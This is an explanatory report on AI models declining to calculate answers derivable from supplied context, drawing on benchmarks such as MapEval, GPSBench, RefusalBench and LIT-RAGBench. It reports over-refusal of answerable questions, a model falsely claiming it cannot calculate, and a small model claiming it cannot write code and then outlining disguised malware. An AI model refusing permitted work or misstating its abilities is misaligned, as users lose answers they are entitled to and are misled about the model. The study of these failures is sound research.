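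The margin for error also depends on the question, so an outside fact that is harmless in one question can change the answer to another. If the options had been 279, 280 and 281 km, treating the Earth as a sphere could have changed the choice, and the model would have needed a more accurate description of the Earth's shape.

### An average that the context cannot supply

The deductive reading does not require a model to calculate whenever the context contains numbers. Muhamed and colleagues give the example of a question about the average income in a city when the context contains only two people's salaries. A model can easily average the two salaries, but the result is not the city's average, so the correct response is to decline.

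In a variant in their prompt, the question is the average salary at a company with fifty employees, and the context gives only two of the salaries. Suppose these are $40,000 and $60,000, which average $50,000. The company's average is $30,800 if the other 48 employees earn $30,000 on average, and $88,400 if they earn $90,000. The two known salaries cover only 4% of the workforce, so the answer depends almost entirely on salaries missing from the context.

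The radius missing from the distance question has a well-known value, and even a 5% error in it would leave the answer unchanged. General knowledge can't supply the missing salaries in the same way. A model could draw a typical industry wage from its training, but using it would replace this company's actual salaries with an outside estimate, which a grounding instruction clearly rules out.

Muhamed and colleagues include another example of a partly answerable request. A user asks about a company's growth over the past decade, and the context gives sales of $10 million in 2021 and $12 million in 2022. The model can calculate that sales grew by 20% in that year but cannot assume the same rate for the other nine years. Their prompt requires the model to reply with only a refusal code. Outside a test, a model could report the 20% growth and explain that the context has no figures for the rest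 of the decade.

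## The case for declining because the calculation may be wrong

A model that often gets a calculation wrong may do better to decline it, even if its instructions allow it. A traveller may plan a day around a wrong distance, but will check a map if the model gives none. The strength of this argument depends on how accurate the model is, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether the model can identify the calculations it is likely to get wrong.

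### Inability and unreliability

Gemma 2 9B declined the Eiffel Tower question by saying "I can't perform calculations", which is almost certainly false as a general statement. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems, ten times each, without tools. The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, is a third of Gemma's size, but it solved 1,915 of the problems correctly all ten times.

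"I often get this kind of calculation wrong" would have been a more accurate reply than a claim of inability. On the 47 MapEval questions that ask for a straight-line distance, Gemma chose the right option 14 times, and random guessing among four options would get about 12. With that warning, the user could decide whether a doubtful figure is still worth having. A claim of inability suggests that there is no point in asking the model for any calculation, even a subtraction.

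A model's statement that it can't do something is weak evidence that it can't, because models also claim inability when the obstacle is something else. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies refusals and calls those that claim a lack of ability "capacity-based". In one example, a user asked Zephyr 7B, a small chat model, for code that disguises malicious software as a legitimate app. The model replied that it was "not capable of writing code" and then outlined how to build the program.

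### Distances with and without a calculator

Dihan and colleagues ran the 47 distance questions on eleven models, first with the context alone and then with a calculator. All the models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Correct unaided | Correct with the calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.06% | 85.11% |
| GPT-4o | 46.81% | 70.21% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.29% | 72.34% |
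| GPT-4o-mini | 34.04% | 78.72% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.79% | 68.09% |

The researchers built the calculator to apply the haversine formula to two points and, for questions about direction, to work out the bearing, the compass angle from one place to the other. A model no longer had to recall the formula or the Earth's radius, or do any trigonometry. It presumably still had to pick the right coordinates out of the passage and match the result to an option. Claude missed seven of the 47 questions even with the calculator.

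These scores count only correct choices, so a refusal and a wrong distance are scored the same. Gemini's 29 unaided misses could be mostly refusals or mostly bad arithmetic. The calculator may have helped both by correcting the arithmetic and by indicating to a model that might otherwise have declined that calculation was allowed.

The multiple-choice format also inflates the models' scores. If Claude had worked out 16 distances and guessed the other 31 at random, it would have scored about 24, which is what it got. When Dihan and colleagues removed the options, Claude's accuracy on questions about places, a category that includes distances and directions, fell from 73.44% to 43.75%. An automatic grader marked the open answers and made some mistakes, but the drop is probably too large to be all grading error.

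### What later models can calculate

Newer models are much better at distances. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, February 2026) tested 14 models without tools on 17 tasks involving coordinates and places, with 57,800 samples in all. A typical distance question gives two towns with their coordinates and asks for the distance between them in kilometres, with no options to choose from.

| Task | Mean of 14 models | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-8B |
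|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 90.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 68.2 |
| Bearing | 77.6 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 45.1 |
| Conversion to another coordinate system | 39.3 | 90.8 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 3.8 |
| A point partway along a route | 16.1 | 71.4 | 52.1 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| Area of a polygon | 11.0 | 43.4 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The researchers describe the score for numerical answers as 100% minus the average percentage error. The mean of 90.6 for distance therefore means answers were off by 9.4% on average, not that 90.6% of them were right. On the Eiffel Tower question, an error of 9.4% is about 26 km, enough to make a model choose the wrong option. GPT-5.1's average error of 0.1% would be about 300 metres. Nine of the 14 models had an average error small enough to leave 280 km as the nearest option, although an average can hide a few very large mistakes.

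Percentage error suits bearings less well than distances. A model that answers 359° when the right bearing is 1° is two degrees out, but a plain percentage calculation would give an error of 35,800%. Some of the gap between the distance and bearing errors may therefore come from the scoring.

By early 2026, then, the risk of a wrong answer was no longer a good reason for the best models to decline a distance question. Their scores may understate their ability, because the researchers set the reasoning models to think briefly or not at all before answering. But Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, had an average error of about 32%.

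Calculations with more trigonometric steps went badly. To find the midpoint of a route, a model has to convert both places into three-dimensional vectors, find the angle between them, combine the vectors with the right weights and convert the result back to latitude and longitude. On a route from West Englewood in the United States to Achaguas in Venezuela, GPT-4.1 gave a midpoint that was off by about 8 km. Truong and colleagues attributed this to accumulated rounding errors.

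GPT-4.1 did far worse on the area of a polygon with four Australian places at its corners. It named the correct formula, wrote "Approximate calculation yields" and gave 2,200,000 km², nearly six times the true area of 371,518 km². Nine of the 14 models scored zero on polygon areas, including GPT-5-mini, which scored 99.9 on distances. A model that declined every calculation would avoid such errors but would also withhold accurate distances.

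### When declining pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and declining scores 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, it can expect p − (1 − p)c points from answering. That is more than zero when

p > c/(1 + c), or equivalently c < p/(1 − p).

At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unaided accuracy of about 0.51, answering is worthwhile only if c is below about 1.04, which means a mistake can do at most about as much harm as a right answer does good. With the calculator, its accuracy was about 0.85, and the limit rises to about 5.7. The calculator raises Gemini 1.5 Pro's limit from 0.62 to 2.6 and Gemma's from 0.42 to 2.1. Without it, Gemma should therefore have declined distance questions even if a mistake did only half as much harm as a right answer did good. These limits treat every miss as a wrong answer. If some of Gemini's misses were refusals, it was right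 more often when it did answer, and its true limit was higher.

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, state the same rule in terms of a confidence target, t. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (They print a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

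Most tests don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model could only gain by guessing. MapEval's distance questions work the same way, and a refusal there scores less on average than a random choice. For a real user, the harm from a mistake depends on what the user plans to do. A tourist who hears 284 km instead of 280 loses nothing. A pilot working out fuel for a small aircraft might reasonably consider a bad error 100 times as harmful as a right answer is useful, and the model would then need to be more than 99% sure to justify answering.

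Declining can also hurt the user, which the simple rule leaves out. If the user loses d points by going without an answer, answering is better when p > (c − d)/(1 + c). With c at 2, the answer needs a 67% chance of being right if the user loses nothing when the model declines, but only a 50% chance if the user loses half a point. Someone with a map open loses little from a refusal, while someone who can only reach the assistant by text message may lose a lot.

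The prompt rarely specifies c, so the model has to use its own tolerance for risk. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with a fixed penalty for errors gives a model one tolerance for risk, which it then applies to every user. The paper instead proposes training the model to follow a confidence target written in the prompt. A developer could then ask for distances only when they are 95% likely to be right.

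The rule applies to each question separately, so overall accuracy is a poor guide. Claude answered 24 of 47 questions correctly. With a penalty of 2 for each wrong answer, answering everything would score 24 − 46 = −22, and declining everything would score 0. If Claude could answer only the 24 questions it would get right, it would score 24.

### Whether models can judge their own calculations

The most direct evidence on arithmetic suggests that small models judge their own ability badly. Cheng and colleagues tested each model ten times on each of 4,000 problems, then offered it a calculator and recorded when it used it. They counted a model as needing the calculator for any problem it had failed at least once.

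| Model | Used the calculator when it needed it | Used the calculator when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% |

Llama-3.2-3B chose the calculator more often on problems it could solve without it than on problems it couldn't. Across the four models, the choice of whether to use it did not match the model's ability on 26.5% to 54.0% of problems. Declining to calculate also requires a model to assess whether its own arithmetic is good enough, though it is a different action from choosing a calculator.

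Models may contain information about their likely errors that they don't use when deciding whether to calculate. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested six models on tasks that included arithmetic, from 235 × 48 up to calculations with numbers in the trillions. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity just before it answered, whether it would fail without a tool. Given one task the model would fail and one it would pass, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, where chance is 50%. It did much better than the models' own written reasoning about whether they needed a tool. A developer with access to the model's internals could use such a signal to decide when the model should decline, but a user who reads "I can't perform calculations" can't see that signal.

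Those words may not even be about the particular model. In one test in *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 to predict which subjects they would find hard, after seeing the actual questions. The predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with the results, compared with 0.40 when the models were asked about "capable AI agents in general", so the models seemed to be describing AI systems in general and not themselves. This test could hardly have shown much self-knowledge, because the models mostly found the same subjects hard. Still, Gemma's claim looks like a common belief about language models, repeated without checking.

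Most of the evidence points to overconfidence, which would lead models to answer too often. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure, so c was 1. They chose tasks so that each model could do about half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, as would declining every one, while perfect judgement would earn about $4.50. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. After several failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the contracts and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

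A more capable model can still misjudge what it can solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Its average estimate for the 87 valid problems was 61.7%, but it solved only nine of them, or 10.3%. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, its estimates would have justified attempting all 87, for a score of 9 − 78 = −69. The estimates were somewhat informative, since it solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and only 5 of the other 70. Even so, attempting just those 17 would have scored −9. A model that can solve nine open research problems should have no trouble with a haversine distance, but this one was still a poor judge of its own limits.

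A model can also be overconfident and refuse too much. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model's average confidence in its answers was about 99%, but that confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model also had the worst over-refusal of those compared. Its refusals are very unlikely to have come from a careful estimate of p, and the same may be true of other models that decline to calculate.

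*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill at a task were unreliable, but that their answers to individual items often gave a useful signal for when to abstain. The tasks involved estimating probabilities, not arithmetic. If the result carries over to arithmetic, a model would do better to base its decision to decline on the particular calculation than on a general estimate of its ability to calculate.

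### Alternatives to declining

A model whose arithmetic may be wrong can show its working instead of declining. A reader can then find a mistake if the working includes the intermediate numbers, which GPT-4.1's polygon answer left out. Writing out the steps can also make the answer more accurate. Kalai and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. It reliably counts the letters in a word by spelling it out.

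An approximate figure is often enough, and it may need much less arithmetic. A degree of latitude is about 111 km, and a degree of longitude is about 73 km at the latitude of the Eiffel Tower and Mont Saint-Michel. The two places are 3.8 degrees of longitude apart, and 3.8 × 73 is 277 km. The small difference in latitude adds about 1 km. A model that gets the haversine formula wrong might still get this one multiplication right, and "roughly 280 km" would have been the right choice. The shortcut still uses the Earth's size, so it still raises the question of whether outside facts are allowed. A figure six times too large is also wrong even with "roughly" in front of it, so the model needs some sense of how far out it might be.

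The best alternative is usually to have software do the calculation. *Spatial-Agent* (2026) describes a system whose tools include functions for haversine distances and bearings, so the model only has to supply the coordinates. A tool like this raises p, as it did for every model in the MapEval test, and so makes answering better than declining in more cases.

However, the tool helps only if the model uses it when needed. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a study of how small models learn from larger ones, gave models a calculator and told them to use it only when direct calculation "risks an error". A small Gemma 3 model never used it with those instructions, and the researchers had to reword them. For distances, a developer can avoid this problem by requiring the model to use the tool every time, since calculating a distance in software takes almost no computing time.

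Gemini and Gemma had no tool available in the Eiffel Tower example. Even with the calculator, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 85% would have been below the 90% needed when a mistake loses 9 points. Declining is most defensible when a weak model has no tool and a mistake would be serious. The model's response can still include the two pairs of coordinates, the name of the haversine formula and a warning that its arithmetic is unreliable, which leaves the user much closer to an answer than "I can't perform calculations".

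## How over-cautious refusals are measured, and how common they are

A test that measures both over-abstention and missed abstention needs some questions that are answerable from the context and some that aren't. It sorts the replies into four groups and counts each one.

| | Model answered | Model declined |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions | a | b |
| Unanswerable questions | c | d |

Over-abstention rate = b / (a + b)

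Missed-abstention rate = c / (c + d)

Muhamed and colleagues call these the false refusal rate and the missed refusal rate. Neither rate means much alone, because a model can avoid all missed abstentions by declining everything, or all over-abstentions by never declining. The count a also includes wrong answers, so a model can have a low over-abstention rate and still often answer incorrectly.

The share of all questions that a model declines, (b + d) / (a + b + c + d), is a poor substitute. It rises when a test contains more unanswerable questions, even if the model behaves no differently. In RefusalBench, GPT-4o declined 88.4% of all questions about a single passage, which combines 62.8% of the answerable ones with 95.7% of the unanswerable ones. (The paper's text also gives 88.4% for the unanswerable questions alone, but its charts give 95.7%.)

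The formulas don't define which questions are answerable, so whoever writes the test must choose between the strict and deductive readings. Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusal to answer the distance question was an over-abstention on the deductive reading, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer was a missed abstention on the strict reading.

### Deciding whether a reply is a refusal

Most researchers have too many replies to read, so they ask another language model, the judge, to label them. Muhamed and colleagues make this easier by having the tested model give either an answer or one of seven refusal codes, such as one for missing information. On the single-passage questions, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, labels each reply as an attempt or a refusal. It then scores each attempt from 1 to 5 against reference answers, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

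Claude Sonnet 4 was also one of the tested models and had the best score for refusals on those questions. The codes leave a judge little room for favouritism, but the judge has to look for a code even when other text surrounds it. It could therefore label a reply as a refusal even though the model went on to calculate the right answer.

Replies without codes are harder to label, and a judge that relied on typical phrases could get them wrong. It could label "The passage gives no distance, but the coordinates put the two places about 280 km apart" a refusal, even though the reply contains an answer. It could also mistake a reply for an answer when the reply only repeats the coordinates and names the haversine formula, without giving a distance.

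*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tests how models use retrieved documents. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to check only whether each reply agreed with a reference answer, so a refusal and a wrong answer to an answerable question both score 0. They then counted how many of the failures were refusals, but they do not explain how they identified the refusals.

Small labelling errors matter most when refusals are rare. If r is the true over-abstention rate, m the share of refusals that the judge misses and f the share of answers that it mistakes for refusals, then

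measured rate = r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f

If the judge misses 5% of refusals and mislabels 3% of answers as refusals, a true refusal rate of 5% appears as 7.6%, and a true rate of 62.8% appears as 60.8%. Labelling errors of this size could not explain GPT-4o's result in RefusalBench, but they could change the ranking of models with rates of a few per cent.

### How RefusalBench makes its questions

Muhamed and colleagues start from questions that the context answers, then introduce defects into the question or the context. They do this with 176 instructions, called levers, which cover six kinds of defect at three intensities, with about ten levers for each combination. The model should answer at low intensity, where the question remains answerable, and decline at medium and high intensity.

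| Defect | Still answerable | No longer answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The "rate" for student loans, when the context gives a 4% interest rate | The colour of "the seal", when the context has a grey animal and red wax |
| Contradiction | Whether a lake exceeds 90 km², when the context gives about 100 and 98 | The year of a treaty that two good sources date differently |
| Missing information | The year of a law, after the month has gone from its date | The price of a company that sold for an undisclosed sum |
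| False premise | The chief executive of a firm that the question wrongly calls a Google subsidiary | The burial place of someone who is alive |
| Wrong level of detail | Whether dogs are warm-blooded, when the context says they are mammals and all mammals are | A national speed limit, when the context gives only two cities' limits |
| Opinion or prediction | Whether A is heavier than B, when the context gives both weights | Whether a car is expensive, when the context gives only its price |

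Four language models wrote the altered versions, and a version entered the test only if all four approved it. The models often disagreed, which is a good reason to require unanimity. One human expert then checked 180 items from each of the two question sets and passed 93.1% of the single-passage items and 88.3% of the others. Some faulty items therefore remain, and a few refusals counted as over-cautious may have been reasonable.

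The single-passage set has 1,600 items, each with a Wikipedia passage. The multi-passage set has 1,506 items, each with ten passages, of which at most five are relevant. Each set comes from only 100 original questions, so it contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. The researchers chose single-passage questions that all their leading models had answered correctly before any alteration. GPT-4o's 62.8% refusal rate therefore applies to questions altered to look doubtful, and its rate on ordinary questions should be lower.

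### How often models declined

Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models and variants in June and July 2025. The table gives the rates, as percentages, for nine leading models of that time.

| Model | Over-abstention, one passage | Missed abstention, one passage | Over-abstention, ten passages | Missed abstention, ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8 | 4.3 | 89.1 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.3 | 11.6 | 41.1 | 37.4 |
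| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.7 | 10.1 | 53.6 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 33.0 | 11.0 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.2 | 10.9 | 26.4 | 47.0 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 29.3 | 13.6 | 79.6 | 10.0 |
| Amazon Nova Premier | 29.3 | 15.7 | 20.7 | 53.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 28.7 | 47.1 |
| o4-mini | 17.8 | 21.5 | 32.9 | 47.9 |

Models that refused fewer answerable questions usually answered more of the questions they should have declined. On the single-passage set, the correlation between the two rates was −0.78. In the most extreme case, GPT-4o almost never answered when it should have declined, but with ten passages it answered only 49 of the 450 answerable questions.

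Over-abstention also varied with the set. On the multi-passage set, Nova Pro's rate rose from 29.3% to 79.6%, while Nova Premier's fell from 29.3% to 20.7%. The sets differ in their prompts as well as in the number of passages. Under the multi-passage prompt, the model must also look for language problems before answering and refuse if an ambiguity prevents a confident answer, "even if one interpretation seems more likely". That wording may account for some of the extra refusals.

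The researchers describe wrong answers as rare, at under 3% of responses on the single-passage set, but they count all refusals and responses to unanswerable questions in the total. When o4-mini attempted an answerable question, it gave a wrong or poor answer about 14% of the time, compared with about 11% for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's caution therefore left many answerable questions unanswered. For every 100, it gave about 33 right answers and 4 wrong ones, while o4-mini gave 71 right and 11 wrong. GPT-4o does better on these questions only if a wrong answer does more than about five times as much harm as a right one does good. GPT-4o did better on the unanswerable questions, so the choice between the models also depends on how often users ask for something the context lacks.

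### Refusals that followed the prompt

Some of the refusals that RefusalBench counts as errors were arguably correct, because its prompt required them. The prompt instructs the model to refuse when a question assumes a fact "contradicted by or unsupported by the context". Yet the answer key has an answer, not a refusal, for a question that describes a firm as a Google subsidiary, although the context never mentions Google. It also gives the population of New York as the correct answer to a question that describes the city as the capital of Brazil, although the context names Brasília as the capital.

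Questions with a harmless false premise make up 177 of the 450 answerable questions in the multi-passage set. Over-abstention across the nine models averaged 34.3% with one passage and 45.9% with ten. Refusals that named a false premise account for 8.8 and 12.4 percentage points of those averages. Counting all of these refusals as reasonable would lower the averages to 25.5% and 33.5%, which are still high.

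When models declined an answerable question, they most often gave missing information as the reason, at 21.0 points with one passage and 21.8 with ten. Muhamed and colleagues found that models used this reason as a catch-all, and that they also refused over small numerical discrepancies and over words such as "bank" whose meaning was clear from the context.

### Declining for the right reason

To earn credit for refusal accuracy, a model must decline when it should and name the right defect. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest with one passage, at 73.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with ten, at 47.4%.

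The models scored lowest on questions at the wrong level of detail, where the best model reached 31.1%. These scores make the problem look worse than it is, because the models usually declined but gave the wrong reason. With one passage, the nine models on average answered 5.7% of these questions, and in 81.9% of cases they declined but blamed missing information. The choice of refusal code would matter little to a user who asks for a company's average salary when the context gives only two salaries.

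With ten passages the failure was more serious, because the nine models answered 52.8% of the questions that the context could not settle. The same models also declined nearly half of the questions they could have answered.

A model's stated confidence would not have helped much in judging whether its reply was right. When models rated their confidence in a separate run, they chose the highest level for between 73% and 99% of replies. Claude Sonnet 4 was right in 68.5% of the replies it rated that highly, and GPT-4.1 in 40.6%. Stated confidence was somewhat more accurate for refusals than for answers.

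### Model size, longer reasoning and training

Larger models were not reliably better at deciding when to answer. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 model with 7 billion parameters answered 56.1% of answerable questions correctly, up from 13.0% for the 4-billion version, but refusal accuracy stayed below 17% at every size. In Meta's Llama 3.1, refusal accuracy roughly tripled from the 8-billion to the 70-billion version, while accuracy on answerable questions fell slightly.

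The OLMo 2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved steadily at refusals as they grew, from 5.1% at 1 billion parameters to 19.3% at 32 billion. Their accuracy on answerable questions peaked at 52.4% in the 7-billion version. A model can lose a point on an answerable question by declining it or by getting it wrong, so these scores do not show over-abstention separately.

Longer reasoning barely changed Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy. Muhamed and colleagues let it think for up to 0, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens (the largest limit is roughly 3,000 words) before it replied. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 57.7% to 56.1%, and its refusal accuracy stayed between 71.9% and 73.9%. They tested only one model here, on questions that need little working out, so the result may not carry over to calculations such as a haversine distance.

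The training method mattered more. The researchers compared OLMo 2 models trained to imitate example replies with versions trained further by direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of replies with one marked as better. The additional training raised accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 10.2 points and refusal accuracy by 2.8. According to the paper's text, refusal accuracy improved at every size, but its chart shows a fall of 4.0 points for the smallest model. Nearly all the average gain in refusal accuracy came from the 7-billion-parameter model, which gained 11.6 points on that measure but lost 4.0 on answerable questions.

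### A test that includes calculation

RefusalBench's prompt permits basic mathematics, but the test seldom requires a model to derive an answer. For the single-passage set, Muhamed and colleagues chose questions whose short answer already appeared in the passage. They print 30 levers that leave a question answerable, and none needs arithmetic beyond comparing numbers.

LIT-RAGBench, from March 2026, does include calculation. Itai and colleagues wrote 54 answerable questions in Japanese about invented companies, products and people, so that a model could not recall the answers from training. They then made an English version by machine translation and corrected it. The questions cover four abilities, and most combine two of them:

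- Integration means gathering facts from two or three documents.
- Reasoning means drawing a conclusion that no single document states, or calculating a figure such as a total, an average, a profit margin or a growth rate.
- Logic means matching a question to a differently worded text, for example by recognising that earphones are electronic devices.
- Table means reading tables in several formats.

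A fifth category, abstention, has 60 unanswerable questions. The researchers made 54 of them by removing the relevant documents from the answerable questions. Of the other six, three have contradictory documents and three have documents with a necessary part cut off. The researchers prompt the model to answer from the context and to say when it cannot.

The calculation questions do not supply formulas, so a model has to know how to work out a profit margin. The researchers expect models to apply common business definitions to the text, which amounts to the deductive reading. They measure over-abstention as the share of the 54 answerable questions that a model declined.

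| Model | Declined in Japanese, of 54 | Declined in English, of 54 | Average over-abstention | Average score on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 | 20 | 25.9% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 12 | 21.3% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 12 | 15.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 | 4 | 12.0% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 6 | 8.3% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 5 | 6.5% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 5 | 4.6% | 84.2% |
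| GPT-4.1 mini | 2 | 1 | 2.8% | 82.5% |

The average over-cautious refusal rate across all 15 models tested on LIT-RAGBench was just under 10%, far below the averages in RefusalBench. GPT-4.1's rate was 8.3% on LIT-RAGBench, compared with at least 25.5% on RefusalBench. The rates probably differ because RefusalBench adds a reason for doubt to every answerable question, while most LIT-RAGBench questions are just difficult. A rate from one test therefore can't be used to predict the rate on another kind of question.

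Claude Sonnet 4 declined most often and was also the best at recognising unanswerable questions, which fits the trade-off in RefusalBench. GPT-5 recognised unanswerable questions nearly as well but had only a quarter of Claude's rate of declining answerable ones, so a model can do well on the first without refusing as many answerable questions. Llama 3.1 8B did poorly on both measures, and its refusals seem to reflect confusion more than caution.

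Each language has only 54 questions, so one reply changes a rate by 1.9 points. Given sampling error alone, Claude's English refusal rate could be between about 25% and 50%, and GPT-5's between about 4% and 20%. The order of the models near the bottom of the table therefore means very little. Claude refused 8 times in Japanese and 20 times in English on what should be the same questions. That difference is harder to attribute to chance, although the translation may have contributed.

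The newest model in either test is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the rates are more than a year out of date for the leading models of December 2026.

### Whether reasoning questions drew more refusals

Itai and colleagues report one over-abstention rate for each model and language and do not split it by type of question. They do note that smaller models often failed to find the intermediate step in a chain of reasoning, or refused when the documents did not use the question's own words. One example asks which of two companies ranked higher in 2024. The documents state that one company was second in 2025, up one place from the year before, and the other was first in 2024. To answer, a model has to work out that the first company was third in 2024, which the smaller models failed to do.

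Models also refused for reasons unrelated to inference. When the researchers split a large table into pieces and shuffled them, nearly all models failed to find the relevant data, and they often declined to answer even though the context contained everything they needed.

The published accuracies allow a rough split for Claude Sonnet 4 in English:

1. They imply that 23 of the 54 questions involved reasoning and that Claude failed 10 of those. A refusal counts as a failure, so it declined at most 10 reasoning questions.
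2. Its failures across the four categories add up to 38. Twelve questions belong to one category and 42 belong to two, so most failures count twice, and Claude can have failed at most 25 different questions.
3. At most 15 of those failures were on questions without reasoning. Claude declined 20 questions altogether, so at least 5 of its refusals were on reasoning questions.

Claude therefore declined between 22% and 43% of the reasoning questions and between 32% and 48% of the others. These ranges give no sign that needing to reason made it more likely to refuse. They do not show whether needing to calculate did, because the reasoning category also includes questions that combine facts without arithmetic.

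By the same method, at least 80% of Claude's failures in English were refusals, compared with at most 40% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Itai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 solved every calculation question, while GPT-5 and o4-mini generally took the right steps but made small arithmetic errors. They mention no refusals by these three models on these questions.

### What other tests leave out

Some tests deliberately exclude questions whose answers must be derived from the supplied text. FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 to check whether long answers stay within a supplied document, left out examples that could require mathematics. This is a sensible way to separate grounding from mathematical skill, but a model could refuse every calculation without lowering its score.

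MapEval includes calculation, but Dihan and colleagues score only accuracy, so their results don't separate refusals from other wrong choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered 199 of the 300 questions in the text version correctly. Gemini scored 85% on the 20 unanswerable questions, the highest of any model, compared with 65% for people.

Claude got only 8 of those 20 right, so it tied with Gemini by doing better on the answerable questions, with 191 correct out of 280 against Gemini's 182. Gemini may have lost those nine questions by declining too readily or by choosing wrong answers, so an over-abstention rate can't be calculated from MapEval, even though the clearest example of the behaviour comes from it.

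Gemini's advantage on unanswerable questions also shrank when the models had to fetch the map data themselves. In that version, Gemini got 13 of the 20 right and Claude got 11.

### Two models with the same rate

A single over-abstention rate can hide a model's refusals to calculate. Suppose a test has 80 answerable questions, 60 with answers stated in the context and 20 with answers that must be derived from it.

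| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Declined, of 60 stated answers | 3 | 14 |
| Declined, of 20 derivable answers | 15 | 4 |
| Over-abstention, all 80 questions | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Over-abstention, stated answers | 5.0% | 23.3% |
| Over-abstention, derivable answers | 75.0% | 20.0% |

Model A will repeat what a document says but usually refuses to work anything out from it. Model B declines about a fifth of questions, whether they require repeating the document or working something out. From the overall rate alone, a developer would have no reason to prefer either model, but Model A would be a poor choice for an assistant that answers questions about maps or accounts.

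The overall refusal rate also depends on the mix of questions. If only 5% of the questions had derivable answers, Model A's rate would fall to 8.5% and Model B's would rise to 23.2%, so Model A would seem much more willing to answer. If 80% had derivable answers, Model A's rate would be 61.0% and Model B's would be 20.7%.

On the strict reading, the 20 derivable questions count as unanswerable, so a model should refuse them. Model A's over-abstention rate is then 5.0%, and it answers 5 of the 20 questions it should refuse (25%). Model B's over-abstention rate is 23.3%, and it answers 16 of the 20 (80%). A test that reported results for the two kinds of question separately would be useful both to developers who accept the strict reading and to those who don't.

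Such a test could distinguish the two models even with only 20 derivable questions. Sampling error would leave Model A's rate between about 53% and 89% and Model B's between about 8% and 42%, so the ranges would not overlap. Each question could also be asked twice with the same coordinates, once with a line stating the distance and once without it. If a model answered with the line and declined without it, the missing statement would be the most likely reason for the refusal.

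## What causes the refusals, and what reduces them

A model might decline to calculate because its instructions seem to forbid it, because training has made it quick to abstain, or because it is bad at arithmetic. Gemini 1.5 Pro's reply to the distance question suggests that the instructions were the cause, and Gemma 2 9B's suggests that arithmetic was, though a model's own account of its behaviour is weak evidence. Experiments that change one factor at a time provide better evidence, but few of them involve calculation.

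### Strict and permissive prompts

Canedo put 125 questions to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He varied both the facts in the prompt and the instruction about how to use them. He scored each answer by F1, which combines precision P, the share of the answer's words that are correct, with recall R, the share of the correct words that the answer contains:

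F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "Seoul" and a model replies "Seoul, South Korea", precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5, whereas a refusal gets an F1 of about 0.

| Facts in the prompt | F1, strict prompt | F1, freer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| Correct | 0.579 | 0.627 |

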